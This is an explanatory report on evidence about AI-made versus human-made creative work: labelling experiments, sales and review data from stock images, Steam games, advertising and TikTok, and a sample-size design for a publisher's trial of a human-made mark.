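*Beauty Is Human*, published in October 2026, used an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. AI had made 26 of the pictures. The median score was 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The test also asked people to name their favourite picture. People judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This was true of all 50 pictures, including the AI-made ones.

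Among people with the most negative views of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive views. In every group, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite and believed a human had made it.

The participants were readers of a blog and named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have picked from those they already thought were human-made. An earlier experiment partly addresses this problem, because its 230 participants rated poems before guessing who had written them. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a poem to a person for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale.

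A human-made mark therefore probably only confirms what a reader believes about a novel she already loves. It should be more useful before she has read the book and formed an opinion.

Experiments with paintings, music and poems have repeatedly found that people rate the same work lower when told that AI made it. People give up nothing to rate a work, though. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story, labelled as written by either a person or AI, and asked how much money they would give up, or how much work they would do, to read the rest. Their choices affected what they earned. People rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much money and work to finish it as for the human-labelled one. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

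Other experiments could give different answers. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered auctions for June and July 2026 in which people bid for artworks and for mugs with poems on them. Some bidders learned whether a person or AI had made the work. Auctions are a good way to find out what people will pay, but in these the researchers vouch for the work's origin, whereas buyers must first come to trust a publisher's logo.

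### What people bought

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the largest study of real purchases, covers a marketplace that sells stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the marketplace let artists sell AI images in some categories, as long as they labelled them. Goldberg compared those categories with ones where AI images remained forbidden. Total sales rose by 82%, and sales of images made without AI fell by 28%.

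If a category sold 100 images before the change, it would now sell 182, of which 72 were made without AI and 110, or about 60%, were labelled as AI images. An earlier version of the research, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), put the rise in total sales at 39%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But buyers could see the labels, and many plainly didn't mind them.

The study can't show what the labels did, because every AI image had one. It also couldn't detect a price premium, because the marketplace charged the same price for all images. Someone who needs a picture of a petrol pump for an article may also care less about who made it than someone buying a print for her wall.

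**Games.** Steam doesn't publish sales, so analysts count reviews instead. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that, among 9,879 games released in 2025, those that disclosed AI use had about 53% fewer reviews. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by fragwyz, covers all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Games with an AI disclosure were only about 55% as likely as others to reach 100 reviews, a count that suggests roughly 3,000 sales.

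The disclosure may not be the cause, because developers who use AI to save money may also spend less on everything else. Among the AI games that fragwyz classed as flops, 72% mentioned AI art and the typical disclosure was 13 words long, while the successful ones used AI more broadly and had longer disclosures. Isolating the effect of disclosure requires comparing similar games. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that players' ratings were 11.9 points lower for AI-disclosed games, but warns against attributing the gap to disclosure, because the comparison games were unusually popular.

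Another error, in the other direction, makes disclosure look less harmful than it may be. About 22% of the AI games that earned significant revenue added their disclosure after release. Their early buyers saw no label, but the analysis still counts those purchases as sales of AI-labelled games.

Players hold AI use against games. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of games that disclosed using it than in those of comparable games. But reviewers may have noticed the AI art themselves rather than learned of it from the disclosure.

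**Advertising.** Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared adverts made by people, adverts modified by AI and adverts made entirely by AI, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. The AI-made adverts performed well, especially when AI had also designed the packaging. But disclosing AI use cut the click-through rate by about 31.5% in a field test, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Sales may not fall as much as clicks, since people who click out of curiosity may never buy, but the drop explains why advertisers would rather not disclose AI use.

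The penalty is smaller on social media. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. Likes fell by 7% to 8%, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts, but it did not compare the same posts with and without labels.

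**Music and books.** There seems to be no comparable evidence from real purchases. Deezer's streaming figures don't show the effect of its labels alone, because Deezer also stops recommending the tracks it labels. Amazon's sales figures don't show the effect of disclosure on buyers, because shoppers never see what authors disclose.

No study has shown that a human-made label raises prices or sales in a real shop. Nearly all the evidence above is about AI labels, and a penalty for AI labels doesn't imply an equal premium for human-made ones, especially while most unlabelled books are human-made.

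### A trial a publisher could run

A publisher with enough titles could find out fairly cheaply whether a mark raises sales. It should first decide how large a rise would matter. If it earns $2 a copy on a title that sells 1,000 copies, a $10 registration pays for itself with five extra sales. If the publisher also pays $80 for a review of the drafts, so that the mark has been properly checked, it needs 45 extra sales, a rise of 4.5%.

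The trial could work like this:

1. Choose titles that all qualify for the mark, including those that won't display it. Otherwise the trial compares different kinds of book.
2. Pair them by genre, price, format and sales over the past three months.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. One title gets the mark on its online product page. The other gets a badge of the same size with only the publisher's name, like the plain labels in the fair-trade coffee test.
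4. Keep prices and advertising the same for both titles for three months.
5. Compare how much each title's sales changed from the previous three months.

The number of pairs depends on how much sales move about for other reasons. Let σ be the standard deviation of the change in the logarithm of a title's sales from one quarter to the next. If σ is 0.3, about two-thirds of titles will end up within roughly 30% of the average trend. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the publisher needs

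n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.05)² = 2 × 0.09 × 7.84 / 0.00238 ≈ 590 pairs

or nearly 1,200 titles. The publisher can work out its own σ from old sales records before it spends anything.

| σ | Pairs needed to detect a 5% rise | Pairs needed to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 260 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 590 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 1,650 | 430 |

Most small publishers don't have 1,200 suitable titles. With 50 pairs and a σ of 0.3, a publisher could reliably detect only a rise of about 18% or more, which is larger than the 10% rise from the fair-trade label. A small trial that finds no rise in sales would therefore not show that the mark is worthless. Slow-selling titles are little help, because sales of a book that sells 25 copies a quarter will vary by about five copies by chance.

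The trial needs far fewer titles if each one spends one quarter with the mark and one without, in random order, because each title is then compared with itself. About 300 titles are enough to detect a 5% rise when σ is 0.3. This works only for marks on web pages, since a logo can't be removed from a printed cover. Some readers may also see the mark in one quarter and buy in the next, which would hide part of the effect.

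Another problem is that closely matched titles compete with each other. If a reader buys the marked thriller instead of the unmarked one, the gap between their sales grows by two, but the publisher sells no more books. A publisher with its own online shop can avoid this by assigning the mark to visitors instead of titles, so that half see it on every qualifying book and half never do, and then comparing total spending per visitor. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a trial of this kind at an Asian car-sales site, which divided 152,634 users among seven versions of its pages. Some versions labelled summaries of customer reviews as "AI-Generated" or "Human Editor-Generated", and the researchers tracked users through to buying a car.

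The publisher should also ask a few hundred buyers what they think the mark allows and who checked it. If sales rise because readers wrongly believe somebody examined the drafts, the publisher should start examining them or change the mark's wording.
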